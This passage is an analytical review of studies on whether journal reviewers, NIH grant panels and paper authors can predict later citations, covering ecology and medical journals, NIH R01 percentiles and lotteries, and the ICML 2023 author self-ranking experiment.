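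Bloom (2014), in *Peer review and gatekeeping*, replied as executive editor of *The BMJ* that its editors select papers for potential impact on clinical practice and breadth of interest, not for likely citations. She also distinguishes two tasks that critics of peer review often confuse. Specialists check whether the authors did the work properly and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, while editors choose what will matter to their readers. By this account, the 12 papers rejected without review are not evidence of how well reviewers recognise influential work, because no reviewer at the rejecting journal saw them.

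### Rejected papers in ecology

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, by Timothy Paine and Charles Fox, reaches a more favourable conclusion from a much larger set of journals. They wrote to 52,543 corresponding authors of papers published in 146 ecology journals between 2009 and 2015 and asked where each paper had been submitted before and with what result. About 24% replied, and the usable answers covered 16,981 submissions.

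For every journal and year, Paine and Fox called a submission "high-impact" if it ended up with more citations than 90% of the papers the journal published that year, and "run-of-the-mill" otherwise. They then used a statistical model to estimate how often journals had rejected each kind. At the average journal, editors were 23% as likely to reject a high-impact paper as a run-of-the-mill one before review, and the journal was 41% as likely to do so after review.

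This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because rejection itself affects which papers qualify as high-impact. Authors sent 78% of rejected manuscripts to a journal with a lower impact factor, where the papers probably had fewer readers. A rejected paper counted as the first journal's mistake only if it was cited as often as that journal's most cited articles, without the benefit of appearing there.

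Suppose a journal rejects 16% of its submissions by lottery, about the median rate in the survey, and rejected papers then receive half the citations they would have had. With a typical spread of citations, only about 3% of rejected papers would exceed the citation count that 10% of accepted papers exceed. High-impact papers would then appear only about 30% as likely to have been rejected, even though the journal had no foresight. If rejected papers lost only a quarter of their citations, the figure would be about 64%. The journal's effect on citations could therefore explain much of the result, if not all of it.

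The same problem affects one of the two error rates that Paine and Fox report. Of the rejected papers later published in a journal with a lower impact factor, 3.8% received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them. But half of the accepted papers exceed that median by definition, and the journal's readership helps them attract citations.

The other error rate avoids the problem by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that eventually published them. Of the rejected papers, 9.2% reached that journal's top tenth by citations. Paine and Fox call this a low rate of error, but it is close to the 10% expected by chance, which means rejected papers were nearly as likely as others in the same journal to be among its most cited.

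Their best evidence for foresight comes from comparing previously rejected papers with papers that had gone straight to the same journal in the same year. The difference depends on how far down the journal rankings the authors had moved after rejection.

| Impact factor of the new journal | Citations compared with papers accepted at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| More than 20% higher | 21.9% fewer |
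| Similar, within 20% | 16.3% fewer |
| 20% to 60% lower | About the same |
| More than 60% lower | 3.3% more |

Both groups appeared in the same journal, so its readership cannot explain the 16% gap. When a second journal of similar standing accepted a paper, the earlier rejection still helped somewhat to predict its later citations. However, the gap is small compared with the differences among papers within one journal, where a tenfold range is common. The pattern is consistent with a system that sorts papers roughly into the right tier but cannot pick out individual successes.

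The survey has weaknesses. It reached only authors who had eventually published, so it missed manuscripts that never appeared. Those were probably weaker on average, and including them would make the journals' decisions look better. Authors also reported fewer rejections than took place. At five journals with independent records, the rejection rates from the survey were 58% to 71% of the true ones. Authors were also more likely to reply if their paper had fewer citations than the median for its journal. The comparison in the table largely avoids this last bias because both groups consist of papers whose authors replied.

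### Reviewers' ratings at four medical journals

Studies at several medical journals have compared reviewers' ratings with later citations, and all found a weak relation or none.

Opthof, Coronel and Janse (2002), in *The significance of the peer review process against the background of bias*, compared reviewers' priority ratings with citations for papers at *Cardiovascular Research*. The correlation was 0.14, according to Baethge, Franklin and Mertens (2013) in *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*. Baethge and colleagues also examined 157 articles published in their own journal, *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*. The correlation between more favourable recommendations and citations was 0.06, or 0.03 after adjusting for publication year.

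Baethge and colleagues think reviewers' recommendations are a poor proxy for citations partly because manuscripts change a great deal between the first draft, which reviewers score, and the final version, which other researchers cite. If authors fix the flaws that lowered a rating, the rating should indeed lose much of its predictive power.

The ratings were also too crude to predict much. Reviewers could recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and they chose revision 74% of the time. Two reviewers' recommendations for the same manuscript correlated at only 0.17, which implies a reliability of about 0.36 for the average of the usual two or three reviews. By the attenuation formula, a true correlation of 0.30 between reviewers' shared opinion and citations would then appear as 0.18. With 157 articles, the margin of error is about ±0.16, so the study cannot rule out that reviewers' shared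 opinion predicted citations as well here as elsewhere.

Reviewers at the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* rate a manuscript's potential impact as 1, 2, 5 or 10. *Association Between Peer Reviewers' Priority Ratings of Impact of Research Manuscripts*, by Eysenbach, followed 451 articles published in 2018 and found a rank correlation of 0.10 between these ratings and citations by February 2022. The correlation with altmetric scores, which count attention from social media, news outlets and policy documents, was 0.13. Eysenbach suggests that reviewers may think of impact as effects on society rather than citations. This may be true, but the difference between the two correlations is not evidence for it, because their margins of error are about 0.09.

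The studies of these three journals cover only published articles, and this range restriction lowers the correlations. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) also include rejected papers. They followed all 507 research papers submitted to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in a year, counted citations for three years after publication, and assigned zero citations to unpublished papers. The journal accepted 128 papers and rejected 331, of which 243 were published elsewhere.

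Reviewers rated each manuscript on six qualities. When a paper with above-average citations was compared with one with below-average citations, the more cited paper had the better average rating about 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. A correlation of roughly 0.2 between ratings and citations would produce that figure. The correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper was only about 0.1, so noise in the ratings must account for much of their weak relationship with citations.

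Jackson and colleagues offer several reasons for the disagreement. Editors often deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise, such as one specialist in the subject and one in the method. Some reviewers are also more careful than others, and they have different priorities. These priorities seem to matter, because ratings for clear writing were the most closely related to citations, while ratings for originality were almost unrelated to them. Yet originality, unlike clarity, made a paper more likely to be accepted, independently of the other ratings.

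The editors' decisions appeared to predict citations better than the ratings did. Jackson and colleagues count an outcome as correct if the journal accepted a paper that later had above-average citations, or did not publish one that had below-average citations or never appeared. By this standard, 71% of the outcomes were correct, but a journal that rejected everything would have scored 67%, because most papers had below-average citations.

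A fairer comparison is between the shares of papers with above-average citations, which were 57% for accepted papers and 24% for the others. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between the decision and the outcome. Some of that correlation must come from the decision itself, since a rejected paper that is never published automatically counts as a correct rejection.

They also report that decisions were correct for 69% of papers with three reviewers but only 35% of those with two, and infer that more reviewers improve accuracy. A third reviewer should help somewhat by reducing noise, but that could not plausibly double the accuracy. The journal did not assign the number of reviewers at random, so the two groups probably differed in other ways.

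### Harsher reviews and more citations

All these studies reduce a review to a rating or a recommendation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, examined what reviewers wrote and how authors responded. They sampled 1,000 papers from each year between 2017 and 2024 from *Nature Communications*, which publishes its review correspondence. A language model split the correspondence into separate criticisms, matched each with the authors' reply, and scored the pair from 1 to 10 on four scales:

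- **Opinion strength**: how severe a problem the reviewer identified.
- **Constructiveness**: how far the comment told the authors what to do.
- **Comment quality**: the comment's intellectual value.
- **Revision cost**: how much work the authors reported or promised in response.

Papers that received more severe criticism, better comments and more demanding revisions received more citations within three years. The amount of revision work was most strongly linked to citations, while constructiveness had almost no link. The results held after adjusting for the year, the size and experience of the team, and the number of reviewers and rounds. Severe criticism was linked to more citations mainly when it concerned a paper's novelty, central concepts or interpretation rather than its presentation.

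This can be consistent with the other evidence, in which papers that reviewers like receive more citations, because a reviewer can criticise a paper severely without giving it a low score. A reviewer may demand several new experiments because the paper would be important if its main claim were true. Jiang and colleagues favour the explanation that ambitious papers attract more scrutiny.

The pattern could also arise because the sample contains only accepted papers. If reviewers find serious problems in two manuscripts, one with an exciting result and one with a dull result, the editor is more likely to allow a long revision of the exciting one. Dull papers with serious problems would therefore tend to drop out of the sample. Severe criticism would then be more common among the exciting papers that remain than among the dull ones, even if reviewers had criticised both kinds equally.

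Differences between fields may also contribute to the link. Revision costs were higher in engineering and medicine than in sociology or geology, and citation rates also vary by field, but the analysis did not adjust for field. With 8,000 papers, even a correlation of 0.03 would be statistically significant, so significance does not show that the link is useful for forecasting.

The rival explanation is that demanding reviews improve papers and so bring them more citations. Testing this requires randomly assigning some manuscripts to a tougher review, and the Spanish medical journal *Medicina Clínica* did something close to this in two trials between 2005 and 2010. It randomly assigned manuscripts to the usual process or to one with additional checks, which used specialist methods reviewers and guidelines on what a research report should contain. *Adherence to reporting guidelines increases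 the number of citations* compares how often the 191 resulting articles had been cited by the end of 2016 and concludes that the additional checks increased citations.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the *Nature Communications* data. But the articles had only 1,336 citations in total, or about 7 each, so a few popular papers could easily skew the comparison. The checks had improved the manuscripts only slightly on a standard measure of reporting quality. They also covered methods and completeness, whereas the criticism associated with more citations at *Nature Communications* was mostly about whether the paper's central claims were new and justified.

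## Research grants at the US National Institutes of Health: one data set, two conclusions

Unlike journal and conference reviewers, who judge finished papers, grant reviewers judge a plan. Their judgements are later tested against citations to papers that do not yet exist and that come from work the grant pays for. In the meantime, experiments may fail and researchers may change course. A rejected paper can still be published in another journal, but a rejected proposal may never lead to any research, so most studies of grants cover only funded proposals.

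The largest studies examine the R01, the most common grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research. An R01 typically supports one project for up to five years. As Lindner and Nakamura describe, three assigned reviewers score each application, and a panel called a study section discusses the better-scoring half. All eligible panel members then score the discussed applications, and NIH converts each average into a percentile, the share of the panel's applications that scored as well or better, so lower percentiles are better. Many NIH institutes used to fund applications roughly in order of percentile, down to a cut-off called the payline.

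### Better scores, more citations

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest study in 2015. It covers 137,215 R01 grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. For each grant, they found the papers that acknowledged it within five years of approval and counted those papers' citations up to 2013. The median grant had 116 citations and the average was 291. They modelled the relation as

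expected citations = exp(b × percentile + controls)

With all the controls, b is −0.0158, so a score one percentile point worse is associated with about 1.6% fewer citations. The standard deviation of percentiles among these grants is 10.17 points, so a score one standard deviation worse is associated with 15% fewer citations (exp(−0.0158 × 10.17) = 0.85).

The controls test whether panels merely reward people who already have strong records.

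| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer citations for a score one standard deviation worse |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 15.2% |
| Also career stage, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% |

The applicant's publication record accounts for about a quarter of the trend, and the other facts about the applicant account for almost none of it. Panels seem to learn something from a proposal that they could not learn from a CV. They may also know things about the applicant that are not in any database, such as a reputation for careful work, and the controls cannot adjust for those.

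The trend was stronger for the most cited papers. A score one standard deviation worse went with 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%. Scores had no visible relation to the number of papers in the bottom fifth. At least among funded proposals, this is the opposite of the popular view that reviewers can recognise only poor work.

Most of the advantage was among the grants with the very best scores. Grants with percentiles near zero produced about twice as many top-0.1% papers as those near the 10th percentile, while differences in score between the 20th and 30th percentiles had almost no effect. In *What does peer review know?*, Matt Clancy considers even the doubling modest and suggests that a very accurate panel might have achieved something like a tenfold difference.

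### The grants that compete for the last places

In 2016, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that had percentiles of 20 or better (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*). NIH by then rarely funded grants with worse percentiles, so they thought the full data set, which includes grants beyond the 40th percentile, was of little use for judging current decisions.

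Within this range, citations still fell by an average of 9.6 for each percentile point, but the percentile explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants with percentiles of 2 or better had significantly more citations than all those with worse scores, but no group from the 3rd percentile on stood out in this way. Fang and colleagues conclude that panels cannot tell which of these good applications will be the most productive.

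The reanalysis does not establish that the range from 2% to 20% has essentially no signal, though *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes it that way. Each percentile point has roughly 5,000 grants, and citations per grant have a standard deviation of 574 in the full data. The difference in mean citations between two neighbouring groups therefore has a standard error of about 12, which is more than the average difference of 9.6. Neighbouring groups would look alike even if citations declined steadily from one percentile point to the next.

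Fang and colleagues also suspect that some of the correlation reflects when grants were awarded rather than reviewers' foresight. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while paylines became stricter, so later grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. This objection applies to their own figures, which do not adjust for the year, but it does not explain Li and Agha's trend, which was just as strong among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year.

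### A clear trend and a poor ranking

The two studies found relationships of almost the same strength between percentiles and citations, although their conclusions sound contradictory. If citations follow a lognormal distribution with the median and average that Li and Agha report, log citations have a standard deviation of 1.36. Percentiles in the narrower set have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. Li and Agha's coefficient b is −0.0203 without controls, so a difference of 5.6 points corresponds to a difference of 0.11 in log citations. Dividing 0.11 by 1.36 gives a correlation of 0.08. Fang and colleagues' result is equivalent to a correlation of 0.09.

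Clancy guesses that the studies reached different conclusions because Li and Agha effectively used the logarithm of citations, while Fang and colleagues used raw counts. He reasonably prefers logarithms for such uneven data, but the choice hardly changes how strong the relationship looks in this data set.

With more than 100,000 grants, a correlation of 0.09 is about 28 times its standard error, so the trend clearly exists. But it helps very little in choosing between two applications. The table applies the trend with full controls to three pairs of grants.

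| Percentiles of the two grants | Fewer citations expected for the worse-scored grant | Chance that the better-scored grant has more |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 11 | 3% | 51% |
| 5 and 15 | 15% | 53% |
| 1 and 20 | 26% | 56% |

These figures assume that the trend is equally steep at every score, so they probably understate the advantage of the very best scores and overstate the differences among weaker ones. An applicant who misses the payline by two points has been rejected almost by chance. Even a weak trend is still useful to an agency that makes thousands of awards, as it is to a large conference.

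### The area under the curve

In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015), Michael Lauer and colleagues followed 6,873 new grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which is part of NIH. The grants had produced 62,468 articles, of which 13,507 were in the top tenth by citations for their topic, type and year. Grants with better peer-review percentiles tended to produce more of these highly cited articles. But the percentiles discriminated poorly. The area under the curve, a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups, was only 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

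A grant counts as successful here if it produced a top-tenth article. Each point on the curve plots the share of successful grants that scored better than a given cut-off against the share of unsuccessful grants that did. The area under the curve is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 if they are no better than chance. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen successful grant has a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, counting ties as half, so the panel had ranked the successful grant higher 52% of the time. Jackson and colleagues' 59% for reviewers at a medical journal is the same kind of figure.

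These grants averaged two top-tenth articles each, but the measure counts a grant with one the same as a grant with ten. This is partly why the number of articles can show a trend even though the area is so close to 0.5.

For grants in the top 20 percentiles, Fang and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 0.54 for separating the more cited half from the less cited half. They say that if NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose by score, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. An area of 0.54 implies a chance of only about 53%, so their example overstates how well the panels' scores predicted citations. They also note that 17% of the grants with a percentile of zero had no citations, though some of those researchers may not have acknowledged the grant in their papers.

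Lauer and colleagues found no relation between percentiles and top-tenth articles per million dollars, because better-scored grants also had larger budgets. But Li and Agha found that their trend barely changed after they adjusted for grant size. Dividing output by budget, as Lauer and colleagues did, assumes that a grant twice as large should produce twice as much, so if returns diminish, it makes large grants look worse than they are. A funder deciding how to spread a fixed budget needs to know the output per dollar, but adjusting for grant size is the better way to judge whether panels can recognise promising proposals.

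### What funded grants cannot show

Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH centre that organises most of these reviews, argue that correlations among funded grants cannot validly test the panels. They examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. NIH funded 17.4% of them, and 97% of the awards went to applications at the 30th percentile or better. They compare this with a test for selecting trainee pilots, which had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training when everyone was admitted, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

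Decisions by institute staff created problems besides range restriction. Staff made about 15% of awards as exceptions, to applications whose scores alone would not have won funding. They also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, cutting budgets and durations most for applications with worse scores. A flaw that earned a poor score may therefore have been removed before the research began, while the score stayed the same.

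Li and Agha's data contain signs of such selection. Among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles above 50, those with worse scores tended to receive more citations, presumably because staff funded proposals with such poor scores only when they had unusual strengths.

These problems mostly weaken the correlation, so they undermine the pessimistic conclusion more than the optimistic one. A panel with real predictive ability could easily produce a correlation of 0.09 among funded grants. Li and Agha's trend implies a correlation of about 0.15 across all funded grants. If the trend held across all applications, the correlation would be about 0.40, similar to that for ICLR reviewers, but nobody knows whether it would hold. Budget cuts, by contrast, strengthen the correlation because they leave worse-scored projects with less money to produce papers.

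Lindner and Nakamura also reject citations as a measure of scientific impact, because researchers choose references partly to persuade, and striking positive results attract more citations than equally sound null results. That objection applies to every comparison of reviews with citations. But it would not justify the payline, because NIH has to choose within the same narrow range of scores that makes the data a poor test of the panel.

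As a remedy, they propose funding projects at random from the whole range of applications. No funder has done this, but an economic crisis once produced a partial substitute.

### The stimulus grants of 2009

In 2009, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used some of it to fund applications that panels had reviewed favourably but which had missed the payline, the usual cutoff for funding. *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 of these grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) with 458 that had met the payline in the same year.

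| Median grant | Met the payline | Stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Total funds | $1.87 million | $1.03 million |
| Duration | 4.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Citation impact per $1 million | 2.03 | 2.15 |

Citation impact here adjusts for each article's subject, type and year. The two groups had about the same impact per dollar, which suggests that the payline had excluded worthwhile research. This does not show that the proposals were equally good, because the margin of error runs from roughly 17% lower impact for the stimulus grants to 35% higher. If the stimulus grants' percentiles were ten points worse, Li and Agha's trend would predict 15% fewer citations, which is within that margin. Shorter, cheaper grants may also do well per dollar for reasons unrelated to merit.

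A much larger study, Park, Lee and Kim's *Project Selection in NIH* (2014), did find a difference. It compared 2,790 stimulus projects with 9,866 regular ones across NIH, using each project's most cited paper. The stimulus projects had 9.9% fewer citations, or 13.8% fewer per dollar, and were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%.

The gap nearly vanished when Park and colleagues adjusted for the characteristics of the projects and teams, and they infer that NIH may use these characteristics to recognise good proposals. But they measured team size by counting the people named on the resulting papers. A project that produces more papers will usually have more authors, so adjusting for team size removes part of the difference they wanted to explain.

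The larger study makes it more likely that panels have some foresight beyond the payline, and its 13.8% is compatible with Danthi and colleagues' wide margin of error. However, it compares all the proposals above the line with a selection from below it. Proposals just above and just below the line presumably differed by less.

### Cut-offs and lotteries

Fang and colleagues propose that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and that NIH then choose among them at random or according to its priorities. Fang and Casadevall argue for this more fully in *Research Funding*, also from 2016, where they describe the panels' predictions within this group as barely better than chance.

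The trend in the data gives a rough estimate of how many citations such a lottery would lose. Suppose NIH can afford to fund half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. Funding the best-scored half would produce about 8% more citations than drawing lots among all of them. If NIH funded the top five percentiles outright and drew lots for the remaining places among those from the 5th to the 15th, it would lose only about 2% compared with funding the best-scored half. This narrower lottery would also still use the scores at the very top, where they are most informative.

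Evidence about reliability supports a lottery only for applications near the funding cut-off. Wang cites an Australian study estimating that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. A Swiss study proposed choosing at random among applications whose ranking is too uncertain to justify a sharp cut-off. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards grants in one of its schemes by lottery, after reviewers have screened out weak proposals. A lottery would also create a group of grants chosen at random from a range of scores, which Lindner and Nakamura say a valid test requires, but the test would cover only that range.

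NIH has moved away from strict cut-offs without adopting lotteries. About half of its institutes used these cut-offs, called paylines, until January 2026, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, but NIH no longer allows them (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) also proposes withholding scores and percentiles even from the staff who recommend awards. They would see only whether an application was in the top 25%, in the next 25%, or not discussed. One stated reason is that scores have "imperfect discriminative ability".

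That is true of close cases, but the top category would combine applications whose expected citations differ substantially. Li and Agha's trend implies that a grant at the 25th percentile would have about 32% fewer citations than one at the 1st. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) similarly objects that scores can still separate the top of a group from the bottom, even if they cannot separate applications ranked close together.

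The category would also be too broad to determine which applications get funded. In the blog *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the pseudonymous biomedical researcher DrugMonkey (2026) puts the overall success rate at about 13% in the 2025 financial year, down from about 20%. Staff would have to turn down roughly half of the "most competitive" applications without knowing which ones the panel had ranked highest. The success of the few grants beyond the 50th percentile suggests that staff can sometimes spot what a panel has missed, but staff rarely made such exceptions, and they could see the scores when they did.

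## ICML 2023: authors' rankings of their own papers against reviewers' scores

Authors know their papers better than reviewers or grant panels do, but they have a reason to exaggerate the papers' merits. To use this knowledge, the organisers of the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in the field, asked authors with several submissions to rank them from best to worst. Researchers later compared these rankings with citations.

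### The survey

ICML 2023 emailed its authors on 26 January 2023, just after the submission deadline and before the reviews, to ask them to rank their own papers (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*). It told them that their answers would not affect any decision, and it allowed ties. Of the 4,505 authors with at least two submissions, 1,342 ranked theirs, covering 2,592 of the 6,538 papers submitted that year. The longest list had 17 papers.

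*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) counted citations in the 16 months after the conference opened in July 2023. It had usable data for 1,527 papers by 797 of the authors. Half of these papers had at least 4 citations, the average was 14.7, and the most cited had 979.

### Why a ranking is harder to inflate than a score

An author with five papers could give them all a score of 10, but can rank one higher only by ranking another lower. Ranking them all equal gives the conference no information about which papers are better.

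Authors could still give a false order if it helped them, which depends on how the conference uses the ranking. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed a rule called the Isotonic Mechanism, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. It replaces the review scores y with the closest scores r that agree with the author's order:

minimise Σ(yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … ≥ rₙ

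Paper 1 is the author's favourite and paper n the least favoured. If the review scores already follow this order, they stay the same. Where they contradict it, the rule averages the scores of the papers concerned. Suppose reviewers give papers 1 to 4 scores of 8, 4, 7 and 3. Papers 2 and 3 are out of order, so the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

Averaging leaves the total score unchanged, so it hurts only authors who would rather have a 7 and a 4 than two 5.5s. Su assumes that authors have this preference because each extra point is worth at least as much to them as the one before (a convex utility). This is plausible if a talk or an award is worth much more than a poster. A false ranking will conflict with the reviewers' scores more often than a true one, so it causes more averaging and leaves such an author worse off on average. The proof also assumes that authors know the true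 order of their papers and that reviewers' errors follow the same pattern for every paper. Su adds in *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism* (2022) that only questions based on comparing pairs of papers can guarantee honesty from all such authors, and that a full ranking is the most detailed question of this kind.

The argument fails for authors who want as many acceptances as possible. *Eliciting Honest Information From Authors Using Sequential Review* (2023) gives the example of three papers worth 2, −1 and −1 at a conference that accepts anything scoring 0 or more. An honest ranking gets one paper accepted. If the author ranks the best paper last, the rule averages all three scores to 0 and the conference accepts them all. Rankings are safer when used only to pick an author's best paper, for instance for an award. *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic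 Mechanism* (2026) shows that authors will then rank honestly as long as a higher score never makes them worse off.

The 2023 rankings had no consequences, so authors had little reason to lie. When asked whether they would give the same ranking if it counted, 59.4% said they probably would.

### Citations of top-ranked and bottom-ranked papers

For each author, Su and colleagues compared the citations of the papers that author ranked highest and lowest. They did the same for the papers with the highest and lowest review scores, using both the initial and the final scores. The table gives average citations for 280 authors with several accepted papers and 343 with several rejected ones. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference.

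| Papers sorted by | Accepted: top | Accepted: bottom | p | Rejected: top | Rejected: bottom | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 0.009 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.0008 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 0.13 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 0.65 |
| Initial review score | 23.6 | 18.2 | 0.30 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 0.49 |

The papers that authors ranked first received about twice as many citations on average as those they ranked last. The medians were closer, at 8 citations for first-ranked and 6 for last-ranked papers among those accepted, and 3 and 2 among those rejected.

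Su and colleagues also looked at the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. Of these, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, 14 had the highest review score among an author's submissions, and 15 were accepted by ICML. Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. An article from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, makes the same claim in its title, *Why Authors Are Better at Predicting Impact Than Peer Review*.

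### Whether authors predict better than reviewers

The rankings clearly predict future citations, but it is much less clear that they predict them better than the review scores do. Among accepted papers, the gap is 13.5 citations when sorted by ranking and 7.9 when sorted by final score. Only the larger gap is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two gaps differ. The p-values imply a standard error of about 5 citations for each gap. If the errors were independent, the difference of 5.6 citations would have a standard error of about 7 and would not be statistically significant.

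Which of the two gaps is larger also depends on one paper, which has 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first, but its final score of 5 was lower than those of their other submissions, so it raises the top group's average under the rankings and the bottom group's average under the final scores. If it enters the averages through only one of the 280 authors, leaving it out gives gaps of 10.1 for rankings and 11.4 for final scores, so the gap is then larger for the reviewers' scores. The same reversal happens with the Google Scholar counts that Su and colleagues report as a check. The 75th percentile, which a single paper barely affects, is 21 citations for the top group and 15 for the bottom group under both methods.

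The authors deserve credit for spotting this paper, and finding such papers is arguably the whole point, since a few papers receive a large share of all citations. But one success is little evidence of how often authors would spot the next one.

The evidence favouring authors' rankings over reviewers' scores is stronger among rejected papers, where the gap is 6.1 citations for rankings and 0.8 for final scores. By the same rough calculation, the difference between these gaps is about twice its standard error. The evidence is less convincing with Google Scholar counts, where the gaps are 6.2 for rankings, 1.3 for final scores and 3.8 for initial scores. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the tests treat authors as independent, although co-authors often ranked the same papers.

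Analysing accepted and rejected papers separately also weakens review scores as predictors much more than it weakens authors' rankings, because the scores largely determine acceptance and so vary less within each group. Acceptance itself separates more-cited from less-cited papers about as well as the rankings do. Averaged across the top-ranked and bottom-ranked groups, accepted papers have 20.6 citations and rejected papers have 9.4, although publication at the conference may account for some of that gap.

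The count of highly cited papers avoids this problem, but 17 against 14 is a difference of only three papers. This would not be statistically significant even in the case most favourable to the authors, where the 17 papers they ranked first included all 14 with top scores, because three disagreements would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance.

A paper ranked by several of its authors has several chances of a first place. If two co-authors rank the same two papers in opposite orders, both papers count as ranked first, but only one can have the higher score. Five of the 22 papers came last on at least one author's list, and one paper came first on one author's list and last on another's. Still, 797 authors ranked 1,527 papers, so only about half the papers could have a first place unless there were many ties. Chance alone would therefore give a first place to about 11 of the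 22 papers, well below the actual 17.

There is better evidence that authors' rankings add information to review scores. When Su and colleagues compared papers by the same author that had similar scores, the ones the author ranked higher still tended to be cited more. But a self-ranking can't show whether one author's best paper is better than another author's worst, and a conference mostly has to compare papers by different authors.

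### Foresight, promotion and early attention

Su and colleagues also checked whether authors' top-ranked papers were cited more because authors promoted them more. Authors had posted their top-ranked papers as preprints only four days earlier on average than their bottom-ranked ones, so a head start does not explain the gap. The gap remained after the researchers excluded self-citations. Top-ranked papers also had more than twice as many citations as bottom-ranked ones in the first two months after the conference opened, which is too soon for publicity at the conference to have produced many citing papers.

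These checks do not rule out promotion before the conference, for example through talks, social media or well-documented code. Top-ranked accepted papers averaged 755 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects they like, compared with 347 for bottom-ranked ones. Su and colleagues present this as further evidence of impact, but one would also expect this difference if authors worked harder to publicise their favourites.

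Authors may also keep working on a top-ranked paper after it is rejected but give up on lower-ranked ones. In the full survey, 16.2% of bottom-ranked papers were withdrawn or rejected without review, compared with 9.0% of top-ranked ones. The citation study counts these papers as rejected. If authors abandoned many of them, the papers' low citation counts would partly reflect that choice rather than the accuracy of the authors' rankings.

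Some authors had information that reviewers did not. More than a quarter of the papers were online before the submission deadline, so their authors could already have seen which ones attracted interest. The study leaves out citations from before July 2023, but papers that are popular early usually stay popular for a while. Su and colleagues could test whether this information mattered by repeating the comparison for papers that nobody outside the team had seen when the authors ranked them.

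### How well authors know their own papers

Authors are poor at predicting whether a conference will accept their work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors alongside the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS 2021. They told authors that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of submissions and asked for each paper's chance of acceptance. The median answer was 70%, while NeurIPS accepted 25.8%. Estimates up to 35% were fairly accurate, but above that, papers with higher estimates were not accepted more often.

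Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), so lower is better. Giving every paper a 25% chance would score about 0.19. Even authors senior enough to be invited to oversee reviewing scored 0.33. This overconfidence does less harm to a ranking, because an author who overrates every paper equally still ranks them correctly.

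The rankings in this survey were only moderately consistent with other judgements. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected one higher 34% of the time. Co-authors disagreed with each other about as often (32%). Su and colleagues found similar disagreement at ICML, with rates of 31% for papers with similar review scores and 26% for papers whose scores differed by more than a point.

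Rastogi and colleagues argue that this disagreement violates the Isotonic Mechanism's assumption that authors know the true order of their papers. If a true order exists and co-authors make independent mistakes, co-authors who agree on 68% of pairs would each rank about 80% of pairs correctly. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the figure is lower.

Reviewers are not reliable either. Co-authors' agreement on 68% of pairs of papers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, close to the 0.58 between the mean scores of two whole committees at NeurIPS that year. One author's opinion therefore seems much more reproducible than one reviewer's, although co-authors may agree partly because they have discussed the work.

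In retrospect, prominent scientists mostly consider one of their most cited papers to be their most important. Ioannidis, Boyack and colleagues (2014), in *Bibliometrics*, surveyed highly cited biomedical researchers about their papers from 2005 to 2008. According to Nassi-Calò (2014), in *Paper investigates*, 123 of the 400 researchers contacted replied, and 20 of them (16%) said their most important paper was not among their ten most cited.

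That is weak evidence that authors can predict citations. Allowing ten papers makes a match easier, and respondents could have known the citation counts, which may have shaped their opinions. The sample was also limited to researchers whose work was already well cited, so it excluded those whose best ideas went unnoticed.

### Rankings that affect reviewing

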